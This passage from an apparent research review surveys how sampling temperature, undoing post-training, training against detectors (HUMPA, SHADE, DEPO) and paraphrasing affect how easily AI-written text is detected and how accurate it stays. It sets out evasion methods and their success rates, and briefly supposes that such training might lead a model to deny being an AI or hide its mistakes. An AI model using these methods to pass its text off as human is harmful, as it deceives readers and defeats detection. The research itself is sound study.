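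Excluding unlikely words limits this damage. Top-k sampling keeps only the k tokens with the highest scores. At temperature 2, setting k to 50 would raise the right word's chance in the last example from 9% to 66%. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps more tokens when the probability is spread more widely.

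A cut-off is better at removing absurd choices than plausible mistakes. With the three dates at temperature 1, top-p sampling with p at 0.95 discards 1882 but keeps 1880, so the probability of the correct year, 1890, rises only from 84% to 88%. Setting p at 0.8 would keep only 1890, but it would also remove much of the variety in the wording.

### Fooling people and fooling machines

The first large study of this subject found that people and machines responded to sampling in nearly opposite ways. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, generated text with GPT-2 under three sampling rules. For each rule they trained a classifier, based on Google's language model BERT, on 250,000 machine texts and as many human ones. They also asked university students, who had first worked through ten examples, to judge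 some of the passages. On passages of 192 tokens, where guessing would be right half the time, the results were:

| Sampling rule | Classifier's accuracy | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 40 likeliest tokens | 88% | 64% |
| Top-p with p at 0.96 | 81% | 77% |
| No cut-off | 79% | 71% |

With no cut-off, GPT-2 sometimes picked an unlikely word that made a phrase odd or contradictory, and people notice such errors quickly. Limiting each choice to the 40 most likely tokens prevented many of these errors but made the text use common words slightly too often. The 500 most common tokens made up as much as 80% of the text, whereas in human writing it took at least 1,100 to reach that share. Classifiers detect this pattern, though a person reading a paragraph doesn't notice it.

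Ippolito and colleagues concluded that allowing more unlikely words makes text easier for people to detect and harder for machines. The students' results don't fully support this, since the students did better on text sampled with the top-p cut-off than on text sampled with none, but each rule had only 50 machine passages. The contrast for top-k text is clearer and suggests an early version of the tradeoff, in which the sampling that best evaded a classifier also produced the most semantic errors.

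Later tests of automated detectors have produced broadly similar results. *RAID* (2024), a large benchmark for detectors, found that text from greedy decoding is easier to detect than text from fully random sampling. It also found that a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, significantly reduced detectability. Such a penalty could plausibly affect accuracy too, because an article about the Forth Bridge may need to repeat a name or year several times.

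The type of cut-off has a less consistent effect, which seems to depend on the detector and the model. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) compared several detectors on news text by Gemma-7B, a small Google model. One of the stronger detectors, Lastde++, had an AUROC of 0.93 at temperature 0.7, 0.81 with a top-p cut-off and 0.69 with a top-k cut-off that limited the model to the 40 most likely tokens. The top-k text was the hardest of the three for Lastde++ to detect, although it had been the easiest for the BERT classifier.

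### Detection at different temperatures

The most detailed measurements come from Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*. They took 2,000 human texts from *RAID* and had Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, write a counterpart to each under 37 different sampling settings. They tested Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which works on a similar principle. The human texts had an average perplexity of 14.

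| Temperature | Perplexity of the AI text | AUROC of Binoculars | AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 1.1 | 612 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| 1.2 | 7,049 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 1.3 | 14,476 | 0.002 | 0.17 |

Above temperature 1, the AUROC for Binoculars falls close to 0, which means that the detector separates AI text from human text almost perfectly but swaps the labels. If it couldn't tell them apart, the AUROC would be 0.5. Binoculars classifies less surprising text as AI, but at temperature 1.3 the AI text is far more surprising than anything a person would write. Reversing the verdicts would turn an AUROC of 0.002 into 0.998. Anyone who used the normal threshold would still miss nearly all of the AI text sampled above temperature 1.

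Dubois and colleagues point out that a second threshold, for texts that are too surprising, would fix Binoculars. It would help Fast-DetectGPT less, because reversing that detector's scores at temperature 1.1 only raises its AUROC from 0.37 to 0.63. With a mild repetition penalty, Fast-DetectGPT's scores for human and AI text overlapped almost completely, while Binoculars again separated the two, but with the order of the scores reversed.

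Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *TempParaphraser* that raising the temperature significantly reduces detectors' accuracy, and they built a rewriting method that imitates the effect. Accuracy at a fixed threshold can fall because the text has become more like human writing, or because it has become strange in a way the detector's designers didn't expect. Only text that has become more like human writing would also evade a better detector.

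When Dubois and colleagues trained a classifier only on text generated at temperatures below 1, it was right 63% of the time on text generated at temperatures above 1. When they trained it on a mixture of all the settings, its accuracy was at least 95% on every group. But its average accuracy fell to 72% when they replaced the human test texts with news articles from another source, apparently because it had fitted too closely to the human texts it was trained on. *WaveDetect* (2026) found that on *RAID* text, Binoculars scored between 0.46 and 0.90 depending on the sampling rule, while the best version of the paper's own new detector never scored below 0.95.

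If high temperatures make text easy to recognize for a detector that has learned what to expect, text should be hardest to detect at intermediate temperatures. *Detection Avoidance Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the detection rate for AI-written tweets was lowest at temperature 1, where word probabilities were closest to those in human tweets, and rose as the temperature moved away from 1 in either direction. The perplexities in the table also fit this pattern, since human text (14) falls between AI text sampled at temperature 0.9 (11) and at temperature 1 (38).

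There is a good theoretical reason for detectability to be lowest near temperature 1. A base model, which is trained only to continue text, learns to predict what people write. Sampling at temperature 1 leaves those predictions unchanged, and any other temperature distorts them. Assistants have had further training that moves them away from human writing, so the temperature at which they are hardest to detect may not be near 1.

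A lasting tradeoff between detectability and accuracy would have to show up mainly between temperatures 0 and 1, because above 1 text soon becomes both less useful and easier to catch with a detector built to expect it. Dubois and colleagues describe grammatical errors and even switches from one language to another. They didn't measure accuracy, but such text can hardly be a reliable source of facts. Somebody who raises the temperature that far gives up accuracy for an advantage that lasts only until the detector gets a second threshold.

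### Accuracy between temperatures 0 and 1

In that range, most models lose little accuracy. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 openly available models on questions about sets of documents. Roig generated the documents from a database of invented facts so that a program could check every answer. Each model answered at temperatures 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each.

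Temperature 0 gave the highest overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations (60%) of model, document length and hardware. If temperature made no difference, each of the four settings would be best in about a quarter of the combinations, so the advantage is probably real, but it is small. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, the median gap between a model's best and worst temperature was around 2 percentage points, compared with more than 70 between the best and worst models.

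Some of the questions were about people or things that weren't in the documents, so any specific answer had to be invented. Temperature 0 gave the lowest rate of invented answers in 42 of the 90 combinations (47%), and one of the three higher temperatures did in the other 48. If temperature made no difference, each of the four settings would be expected to have the lowest rate in about 25% of combinations, so the result, if anything, favors temperature 0. Roig takes it as evidence that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, but the count of 48 combines three settings.

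The case against temperature 0 is stronger for another kind of failure, endless repetition. A model that always picks the most likely next token may never stop repeating itself once it starts, because more repetition is the most likely continuation at each step. When given 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B kept generating text until it reached the length limit in 14% of its answers at temperature 0 and 2% at temperature 1. A little randomness can break the loop, so the least random setting is not always the most useful, even for someone who cares only about facts.

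Recalling obscure facts from memory should be a harder test than reading an answer out of a document, where the model can copy the right words. When it relies on memory, a model is likely to have several candidates with similar scores. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. A model got full credit only if it gave every documented answer and no wrong one.

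Pan and colleagues tested four models at temperatures 0 and 1, keeping everything else the same. The share of questions with full credit changed by at most 0.46 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Wrong or missing answers became slightly more common at temperature 1 in three of the models, by up to 1.4 points, and slightly less common in the fourth. The models earned full credit on only 11% to 23% of the questions, so the test wasn't too easy to show a difference.

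Weak models can lose much more accuracy. In Roig's test, Llama 3.2 3B answered 43% of questions correctly at its best temperature and 34% at temperature 1, a loss of about a fifth of its correct answers. Large models can also be sensitive to temperature, as Llama 3.1 405B, which is more than a hundred times larger, had a gap of almost 8 points between its best and worst temperatures.

In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026) tested four older models with about 7 billion parameters each on medical questions. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how closely its facts matched those in a reference answer. Between temperatures 0 and 1, three models' scores changed by no more than about 0.02. The fourth model, Falcon-7B, fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one set of questions and from 0.45 to 0.39 on the other. These scores don't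 show what share of Falcon's statements were false, but a fall of that size suggests many more errors or omissions.

### Accuracy above temperature 1

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) tested five models at temperatures up to 2 in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*. The models answered each general-knowledge question ten times at each temperature, without any documents. Accuracy fell steadily in all five as the temperature rose. The two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less.

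The design exaggerates the damage somewhat. Fastowski and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly at temperature 0, so its accuracy could only fall. This excluded questions that greedy decoding got wrong and random sampling sometimes got right, like the one with 1880 ranked first. The five-token limit on answers also left the model no room to correct a bad start. On the other hand, such short answers don't show the errors that one strange word can cause in the rest of a paragraph.

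Some answers were much more stable than others. Numbers and places tended to be the most stable, and the names of people or groups the least. Fastowski and colleagues suggest this is because a name usually takes more tokens than a year, which gives the model more chances to go wrong. For example, if the right token has a probability of 84% at each step, a one-token year comes out right 84% of the time, but a four-token name only about half the time. Readers checking text generated at a high temperature might therefore want to start with the names.

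In one small experiment, errors became less frequent as the temperature rose. Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, had GPT-4.1-nano rewrite 25 invented résumés to suit particular job advertisements. Without safeguards, the number of detected errors per résumé fell from 2.48 at temperature 0 to 1.80 at temperature 1. Most of the errors were mentions of cloud-computing services that the original résumé hadn't included. The model's most probable choice may often have been the term in the advertisement, in which case random sampling would sometimes have avoided it.

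That explanation is speculative, and the difference could easily be chance, since the 95% margin of error at temperature 0 was ±1.5 errors per résumé. With safeguards in place, errors changed in the opposite direction, from 0.12 to 0.24 per résumé, but that was only an increase from three errors to six across all 25 résumés.

The mistakes that randomness adds may be easier to catch. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, trained programs to spot a model's false answers from its internal activity. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, these programs did better at higher temperatures, even with equal numbers of true and false answers at each temperature. One possible reason is that a random slip looks different inside the model from a mistake the model makes consistently. The programs need access to the model's internal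 activity, so they can't help a reader who has only the finished text.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Temperature changes the probabilities themselves, so it affects calibration more directly than accuracy. Take the three dates again and suppose that the model is perfectly calibrated at temperature 1. Over many questions like this one, the first candidate is then right 84% of the time, the second 11% and the third 4%. The model draws one date at random, and somebody records the probability that it had at that temperature:

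| Temperature | How often the chosen date is right | Average recorded probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 96% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 56% | 47% |

The probabilities are calibrated only at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the answers are more accurate, but the probabilities are overconfident. At temperature 2 the answers are less accurate and the probabilities are too low. In this example, always choosing the most probable date would be right 84% of the time.

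Anyone who only wants to know how sure the model is can easily avoid the miscalibration by recording the probabilities before applying the temperature, since the setting doesn't change them. Fastowski and colleagues recorded them afterwards and saw the expected flattening, with the average probability of the generated answers falling as the temperature rose, although some answers remained correct throughout. The model's initial uncertainty only roughly predicted when an answer would fail. Its correlation with the temperature at which accuracy dropped below half was about −0.48 for most models and −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini.

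A low temperature can make a model miscalibrated, because the model then produces its most likely statements more often than they occur in its training text. By Kalai and Vempala's theorem, a model miscalibrated in this way can hallucinate less. This overproduction also fits the high detection rates that Dubois and colleagues found at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, can disturb calibration before anyone changes the temperature.

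Readers rarely see token probabilities, but they do see phrases such as "probably" or "I'm 90% sure", which the model also samples as tokens. Suppose that, after writing the correct year, a model gives "certainly", "probably" and "possibly" scores of 4, 2 and 1. These are the same scores as in the date example, so the model writes "certainly" 98% of the time at temperature 0.5 but only 63% of the time at temperature 2. At the higher temperature, one reader in seven would see "possibly", even though the year is just as correct.

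A higher temperature should therefore make stated confidence vary more from one answer to the next. It could make a model overconfident or underconfident on average, depending on which phrase was most likely to begin with. A model that habitually writes "certainly" when it should write "probably" might even become better calibrated. The accuracy experiments described here scored the answers or, in Fastowski and colleagues' case, the token probabilities, and didn't measure stated confidence.

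### Two curves from different experiments

The detection and accuracy figures come from different experiments, so combining them takes some guesswork. Dubois and colleagues measured how well detectors recognized texts of several hundred words, while the accuracy tests mostly used questions with short answers. The closest match is Llama 3.2 3B, which appears in three of the studies, but Dubois and colleagues used its base version, while the other two studies, by Roig and by Fastowski and colleagues, used the version trained to follow instructions.

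This model does seem to become less accurate as its text becomes harder to detect. As the temperature rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the AUROC of Binoculars falls from 0.99 to 0.94, and it must fall much further around temperature 1 before the scores reverse. At temperature 1, the model gives about a fifth fewer correct answers than at its best setting. Factual articles written with this model to evade Binoculars would probably contain more errors as a result.

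Stronger models seem to lose much less accuracy when sampled more randomly. The four that Pan and colleagues tested in 2026 recalled facts about equally well at temperatures 0 and 1. We don't know how much harder to detect they became, but *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* provides some indirect evidence from another capable model, GPT-5-chat. On its stories, a simple detector based on the likelihood of the text had an AUROC of 0.67 at temperature 0.7 and 0.57 at the default temperature with a light top-p cut-off. If the same held for the models Pan and colleagues tested, more random sampling could make them somewhat harder to detect with almost no loss of accuracy.

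The benefit to the evader would also be small, because a detector with an AUROC of 0.67 is already not much better than guessing. These measurements date from 2025, before Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, the two systems that did best in Desai and colleagues' test. Those systems may rely on features of style and structure that remain when the temperature changes. If so, choosing words more randomly would do little to hide a strong model's text from them, whatever its effect on accuracy.

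## Experiments that change how the model is trained

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It also changes how the model writes (*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, 2025). If detectors mainly respond to that change, undoing it should make the model's text harder to detect, but the model would also lose whatever else post-training had improved.

### Base models look human to detectors

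Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, compared base models directly with the assistants made from them. They took the first sentences of 256 human-written passages, such as news stories and encyclopedia articles, and had each model continue them. Two commercial detectors then scored the continuations alone. For Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, they gave these average probabilities that a human was the author:

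| Version of Llama-3-8B | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Assistant | 30.3% | 17.1% |

The gap was similar for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model, and also when an AI had written the opening sentence. Nobody had tried to disguise any of this text. Xu and colleagues conclude that current detectors respond more to the effects of post-training than to any feature shared by all AI text.

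Text from base models can still be detected. Dubois and colleagues also used a base model, and Binoculars easily recognized the texts it generated at low temperatures. Newer detectors, such as Pangram 4.1, may do better than the versions in this test.

The base model and the assistant differ in many ways, so Xu and colleagues added a control. They trained the assistants further on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using only next-token prediction and no detector. The assistants' continuations regained much of the human-like quality that post-training had removed.

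Neither test measured whether the continuations were true. The task would be a poor test of accuracy anyway, because base models and assistants both have to make up the rest of an unfamiliar news story when given only its first sentence.

Post-training makes a model's answers less varied. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of its answers were 42. They also had several models make random choices with given probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and measured the total variation distance between the requested probabilities and the actual choices, where 0 is a perfect match. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance was 0.20 in the base model and 0.54 in the assistant version. For OLMo-2, whose developers released every intermediate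 version, it rose from 0.24 to 0.44 over three stages of post-training.

Raising the temperature can't easily reverse this. On some of these tasks, GPT-4o's most likely answer had a score about 14 higher than the second most likely. By the temperature formula, a 70/30 split between them would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

The assistant still had much of the information that was missing from its answers. Jang and colleagues used GPT-4o to predict how Americans answer 100 survey questions. The total variation distance (TV) from the real results was 0.46 when it played one respondent at a time, but 0.22 when it estimated the percentages directly. Post-training can therefore narrow what a model writes without erasing what it has learned, and restoring the variety needn't erase that knowledge either. For facts, though, more variety can mean more errors, as it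 does at higher temperatures.

People who use a commercial model may not be able to undo its post-training. Xu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-nano through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using the same data that had made text repeatedly rewritten by open models look human. Detectors still classified GPT-4.1-nano's output as AI, possibly because OpenAI mixes in some post-training of its own, but the researchers had no way to check.

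### Accuracy and usefulness

An earlier experiment was very similar to the one with web pages, but measured the model's abilities instead of its detectability. Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, trained the assistant version of Llama 3 8B on a billion tokens of recent news:

| Test | Base model | Assistant | Assistant after training on news |
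|---|---|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 19% | 53% | 41% |
| School math problems (GSM8K) | 50% | 75% | 68% |
| Harder questions that need more reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 62% | 64% | 66% |
| Resisting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 44% | 52% | 52% |

The assistant is clearly more useful than the base model. It follows far more instructions, such as a minimum word count, and solves one and a half times as many math problems. Its advantage on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, is much smaller.

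Training on news erased roughly a third of the gains from post-training in instruction following and math, and most of the gains on MMLU-Pro. Some of the damage was to the form of the answers. Under stricter scoring, the assistant's math result fell from 75% to 55%. But scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA, the two tests closest to factual accuracy, didn't fall.

Jindal and colleagues didn't run any detectors, and Xu and colleagues didn't run any of these tests. The two studies also used different texts and perhaps different amounts of training. But both trained an assistant of the same family and size to do the same thing. Their results suggest that this model can regain a human style without losing much factual knowledge, but becomes worse at reasoning and at following users' instructions.

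Poor instruction following can make a text inaccurate even if the model's knowledge is intact. For example, a user might give a model a page of notes for an article and tell it to use only the figures in them. If the model fills a gap with a plausible figure of its own, the article contains an error.

In comparisons of other models, assistants were sometimes more accurate than their base models and sometimes less accurate. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports that six assistants scored on average about 5 points higher on MMLU than their base models. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) reports that three of seven assistants scored higher than their base models on MMLU-Pro and four scored lower. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025)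 suggests that when assistants improve, they are probably making better use of knowledge the base model already had. Base models often need a carefully written prompt to use that knowledge.

The loss of usefulness may be avoidable. Jindal and colleagues trained the base model on the news instead, then added the difference between the original assistant's weights (the numbers adjusted in training) and the original base model's. The result followed 58% of instructions, slightly more than the original assistant. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) tries a related method, also to teach a model new material without damaging its ability to follow instructions. But this approach might not help someone evade detectors, because the added weights may bring back the assistant's recognizable style along with its skills.

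### Calibration before and after post-training

Base models tend to be better calibrated than assistants. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model is 90% sure of half its answers and gets 70% of those right, and is 60% sure of the other half and gets 60% of those right. The gaps are 20 and 0 percentage points, so the error is 10 points, or 0.10.

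The finding that post-training harms calibration goes back at least to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which later papers regularly cite for it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues confirmed it with newer models, using the probabilities that each model gave to the four possible answers to MMLU questions:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, assistant |
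|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every assistant was more accurate but worse calibrated than its base model. Most of the extra calibration error came from post-training, and a small part came from the chat format in which assistants receive questions. The assistants were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when the user supplied it.

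Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested models on questions without a list of possible answers. They had each model answer every question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. If 35 of the 50 answers meant Paris, they treated the model as 70% confident in Paris. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated by this measure when they answered with a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many assistants were overconfident.

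Their explanation is based on what each kind of training rewards. A base model's training penalizes it for giving a low probability to the words that come next. If it were 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence would improve its predictions, and training usually makes improvements that simple. Post-training often rewards a model for answers that people or programs rate highly, which doesn't push it to lower its confidence in the same way.

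A comparison of three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model supports this. The version that had only learned to imitate example answers was still fairly well calibrated, but a version with additional training on preferences between answers was not. Base models can lose their calibration too. They were underconfident when Nakkiran and colleagues had them reason step by step through math problems.

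If this explanation is right, training an assistant on ordinary web pages should tend to improve its calibration, because this training again rewards the model only for good predictions. Xu and colleagues didn't measure calibration, so their control doesn't show whether calibration improved.

Hu and colleagues also undid post-training, but by blending the weights of a base model with those of the assistant trained from it. On GPQA, a set of very hard questions, a blend of the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B had a calibration error of 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the assistant. The blend answered 33.0% of the questions correctly, the base model 31.5% and the assistant 29.1%. Those differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the improvement in calibration is large. For two larger models, the best blends were more accurate than the assistants on MMLU-Pro by more than 4 percentage points.

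However, the closer a blend was to the base model, the worse it followed instructions and the more toxic text it produced. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether the blends were harder to detect. Since detectors classify text from base models as human, they would probably do the same for some of the blends, which would then be less detectable than the assistant without being less accurate or less well calibrated.

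Readers would see little of this improvement in calibration, because it is in the model's probabilities, not in what the model writes about its confidence. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had models state a percentage for each possible answer, the average calibration error was 0.61 for the assistants and 0.39 for the base models. The base models were again better, but their error was still so large that their stated percentages would be of little use. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rephrasing a question changed the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base model.

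Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated base model has to invent some facts.

### Training a model to seem human

Text from base models looks human to detectors as a side effect of how the models were trained. Other researchers have trained models specifically to produce text that seems human, either to people or to detectors.

In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) wanted to make chatbots feel more human in conversation, for uses such as playing patients in medical training. They had GPT-5 compare people and machines in the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's Turing test, then reduced its observations to 16 traits. Brief, casual replies counted most toward being human, followed by small typos and informal grammar. The researchers then trained seven models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, to prefer dialogues that scored higher on these traits.

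In a test, 69 people played doctors, chatted with two chatbots playing patients, and chose the one that seemed more human. Counting partial wins, the trained version of Qwen2.5-14B won 62% of its comparisons, the original version 54% and GPT-4o-mini 34%. The 8-point gain from training is somewhat uncertain because each model had only about 200 comparisons.

Hasan and colleagues write that the training didn't affect the models' overall performance, but their before-and-after benchmarks covered only emotional intelligence. On one of these, EQBench3, a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 34 to 47, while Qwen2.5-14B fell from 55 to 52. The larger models' scores changed little. These benchmarks don't measure factual accuracy, and the team didn't run any AI-text detectors.

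The 16 traits suggest how the training might affect accuracy. Admitting ignorance instead of inventing details slightly raised a dialogue's score, and giving concrete personal details slightly lowered it, so the training doesn't seem to encourage fabrication. The training also strongly favors brevity, which is more worrying because a model could shorten its replies by leaving out qualifications such as "in most patients".

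*Humanizing the Machine* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes HUMPA, a method that trains a small model to write text that the detector Fast-DetectGPT scores as human-written, then uses the changes in that model's word probabilities to steer a larger model. The steering affects every word, including names and dates, so it could change facts as well as style.

It worked much better on some models than on others. Averaged over web text, stories and answers to biomedical questions, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.26 on text from Mixtral, another Mistral model, but only from 0.99 to 0.77 on text from Llama3-70B.

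The largest drop that Wang and colleagues report was for Binoculars on Mixtral's web text, from 0.88 to 0.04. As with high temperatures, a score that far below 0.5 means that the detector usually rated the model's text as more human-like than the human writing. Someone who knew to reverse the scores could tell the two apart more easily than with the original text.

Wang and colleagues measured quality by how similar each text was to a human reference text. They used ROUGE, which counts shared words and word sequences, and BERTScore, which compares the words by meaning. The losses were small. On Llama3-70B, for instance, the share of matching single words fell from 0.29 to 0.27 and BERTScore fell from 0.83 to 0.81. But they reported results only for steering that kept both losses below fixed limits, so the reported losses were small partly because of this selection.

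Neither measure is a good check on facts. "The drug reduces mortality" and "The drug increases mortality" share three of their four words but contradict each other. The biomedical questions were well suited to measuring accuracy, but Wang and colleagues also scored those answers only for similarity.

*Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (Tommasel and Rodriguez, 2026) shows more clearly what such training does to the writing itself. It describes SHADE, a system built for a competition to fool unseen detectors. Tommasel and Rodriguez rewarded Llama 3.2 3B for text that their own detector classified as human. Before training, 1 of 66 texts passed as human. Afterward, 39 passed on the first attempt, and 65 passed when the system could try up to ten times.

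The successful texts were simpler. Their average length fell from 551 words to 374, the share of repeated three-word sequences rose from 4% to 11%, and their vocabulary became less varied, even though shorter texts normally repeat fewer words. Without a penalty for moving too far from the original model, training produced text that just repeated the same tokens.

Much of the advantage disappeared in the competition, where Tommasel and Rodriguez's two entries came sixth and seventh. The model had apparently learned to exploit one detector's weaknesses more than to write like a human.

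Tommasel and Rodriguez didn't measure whether the texts were accurate or still covered everything the prompts asked for. Texts that are a third shorter have probably lost some content, though not necessarily accuracy. They acknowledge that their reward was mainly for evasion and didn't directly account for meaning. Also rewarding the model for preserving meaning might avoid some of the damage, though perhaps with a lower evasion rate.

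### Honesty on other questions

A model that has learned to pass as human might also become less honest in situations unrelated to detectors. It might deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, or cover up its mistakes. HAL, HUMPA and SHADE did not test this. A simple test would be to ask a model the same questions before and after the training, including many unrelated to writing style, and compare how often it gives answers that it has identified as false elsewhere.

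The closest evidence is indirect. In the experiment by Jindal and colleagues, training the assistant on a billion tokens of news didn't change its TruthfulQA score. This is mildly reassuring about training on human writing, but TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, not whether it lies about itself. The training also didn't reward the model for fooling anyone.

The blends that Hu and colleagues made are less reassuring, because they produced toxic text more often as they moved toward the base model. Undoing post-training can therefore weaken good behaviors that are unrelated to style, which could include telling users that the model is an AI. A base model has had no training as an assistant, so it is likely to continue a person's writing in that person's voice, including claims to have a job and a childhood.

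Training against a detector seems more likely to encourage dishonesty than training on news or web pages, because it rewards the model when the detector is wrong about who wrote the text. But the model can earn that reward without learning anything about deception. SHADE's model mostly seems to have learned to write shorter, plainer and more repetitive text, which seems unlikely to make it lie about other things.

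## Experiments that rewrite finished text

When a tool rewrites a finished text, an experimenter can compare the two versions, which makes fidelity easier to study than it is with sampling or training. Accuracy is harder to study because the source is usually AI text that nobody has fact-checked.

### Three designs

In a plain paraphrase, a language model rewords the text once, with no information from a detector. This doesn't necessarily make the text harder to detect, because the rewording model has recognizable habits of its own. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025), a Llama model reworded 2,000 AI texts, and the paraphrases were easier for Fast-DetectGPT to detect than the originals, with its AUROC rising from 0.67 to 0.87.

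In repeated paraphrase, each output becomes the next input. The model is given only the latest version, so it can't restore a detail lost in an earlier round. If each round keeps any given detail 98% of the time, about 82% of the details survive ten rounds, and a text that began with 20 would lose three or four.

The third design uses a detector's score to steer the rewriting. Some systems generate several continuations and keep the one the detector rates most human. Others train the rewriting model by rewarding it when the detector classifies its output as human, as SHADE did for new texts. Unless the reward also depends on meaning, little stops the model from deleting or altering whatever the detector flags.

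### What the similarity scores measure

Nobody wants to compare thousands of rewrites by hand, so researchers mostly use automatic scores. For embedding similarity, a model turns each text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists. If the lists are a and b, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Identical texts score 1. Each text gets only one list, however many facts it contains.

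BERTScore pairs each token of the rewrite with the most similar token of the source and averages the similarities to get the precision P. It does the same from source to rewrite to get the recall R, and the final score is 2PR/(P + R). A rewrite that leaves out part of its source might have a precision of 0.95 but a recall of 0.75, for a score of 0.84.

Two-way entailment measures whether the source and the rewrite each follow from the other. A model estimates the probability in each direction, and the lower one is the score. If a rewrite shortens "The Scottish bridge opened in 1890" to "The bridge opened in 1890", the score drops because the source doesn't follow from the rewrite. An invented detail would also lower the score, because the rewrite wouldn't follow from the source.

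Finally, a language model can read both texts and give a score out of 5 or 10. All four methods compare the rewrite with its source without checking the facts, so at best they measure fidelity.

### Evasion with and without a limit on meaning

The best controlled comparison is in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, by Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind HUMPA. They trained several versions of one small rewriting model, changing mainly what the training rewarded. They tested each version on 1,600 AI texts against the MAGE detector, a classifier that comes with a public collection of human and AI writing.

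They trained one version, DEPO, to evade the detector while keeping an average BERTScore of at least 0.85. The training gave more weight to similarity when the average fell below that limit and less weight when it rose above it.

| Rewriting | BERTScore | Classified as human at the usual threshold | Classified as human at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.7% | 7.8% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.854 | 3.0% | 27.6% |
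| Trained for similarity only | 0.993 | 0.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained for both, with equal fixed weights | 0.837 | 34.7% | 66.8% |
| Trained for evasion only | 0.798 | 89.5% | 99.5% |
| Trained for evasion under the limit (DEPO) | 0.857 | 72.5% | 95.7% |

DEPO's rewrites evaded the detector 72.5% of the time, compared with 3% for plain paraphrases, and were just as similar to their source texts. The version with equal weights evaded the detector less often than DEPO, and its rewrites were less similar to their sources.

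A tradeoff appears only beyond DEPO, where dropping the limit raised evasion by another 17 percentage points and lowered the BERTScore by 0.059. At the stricter threshold, dropping it raised evasion by less than 4 percentage points.

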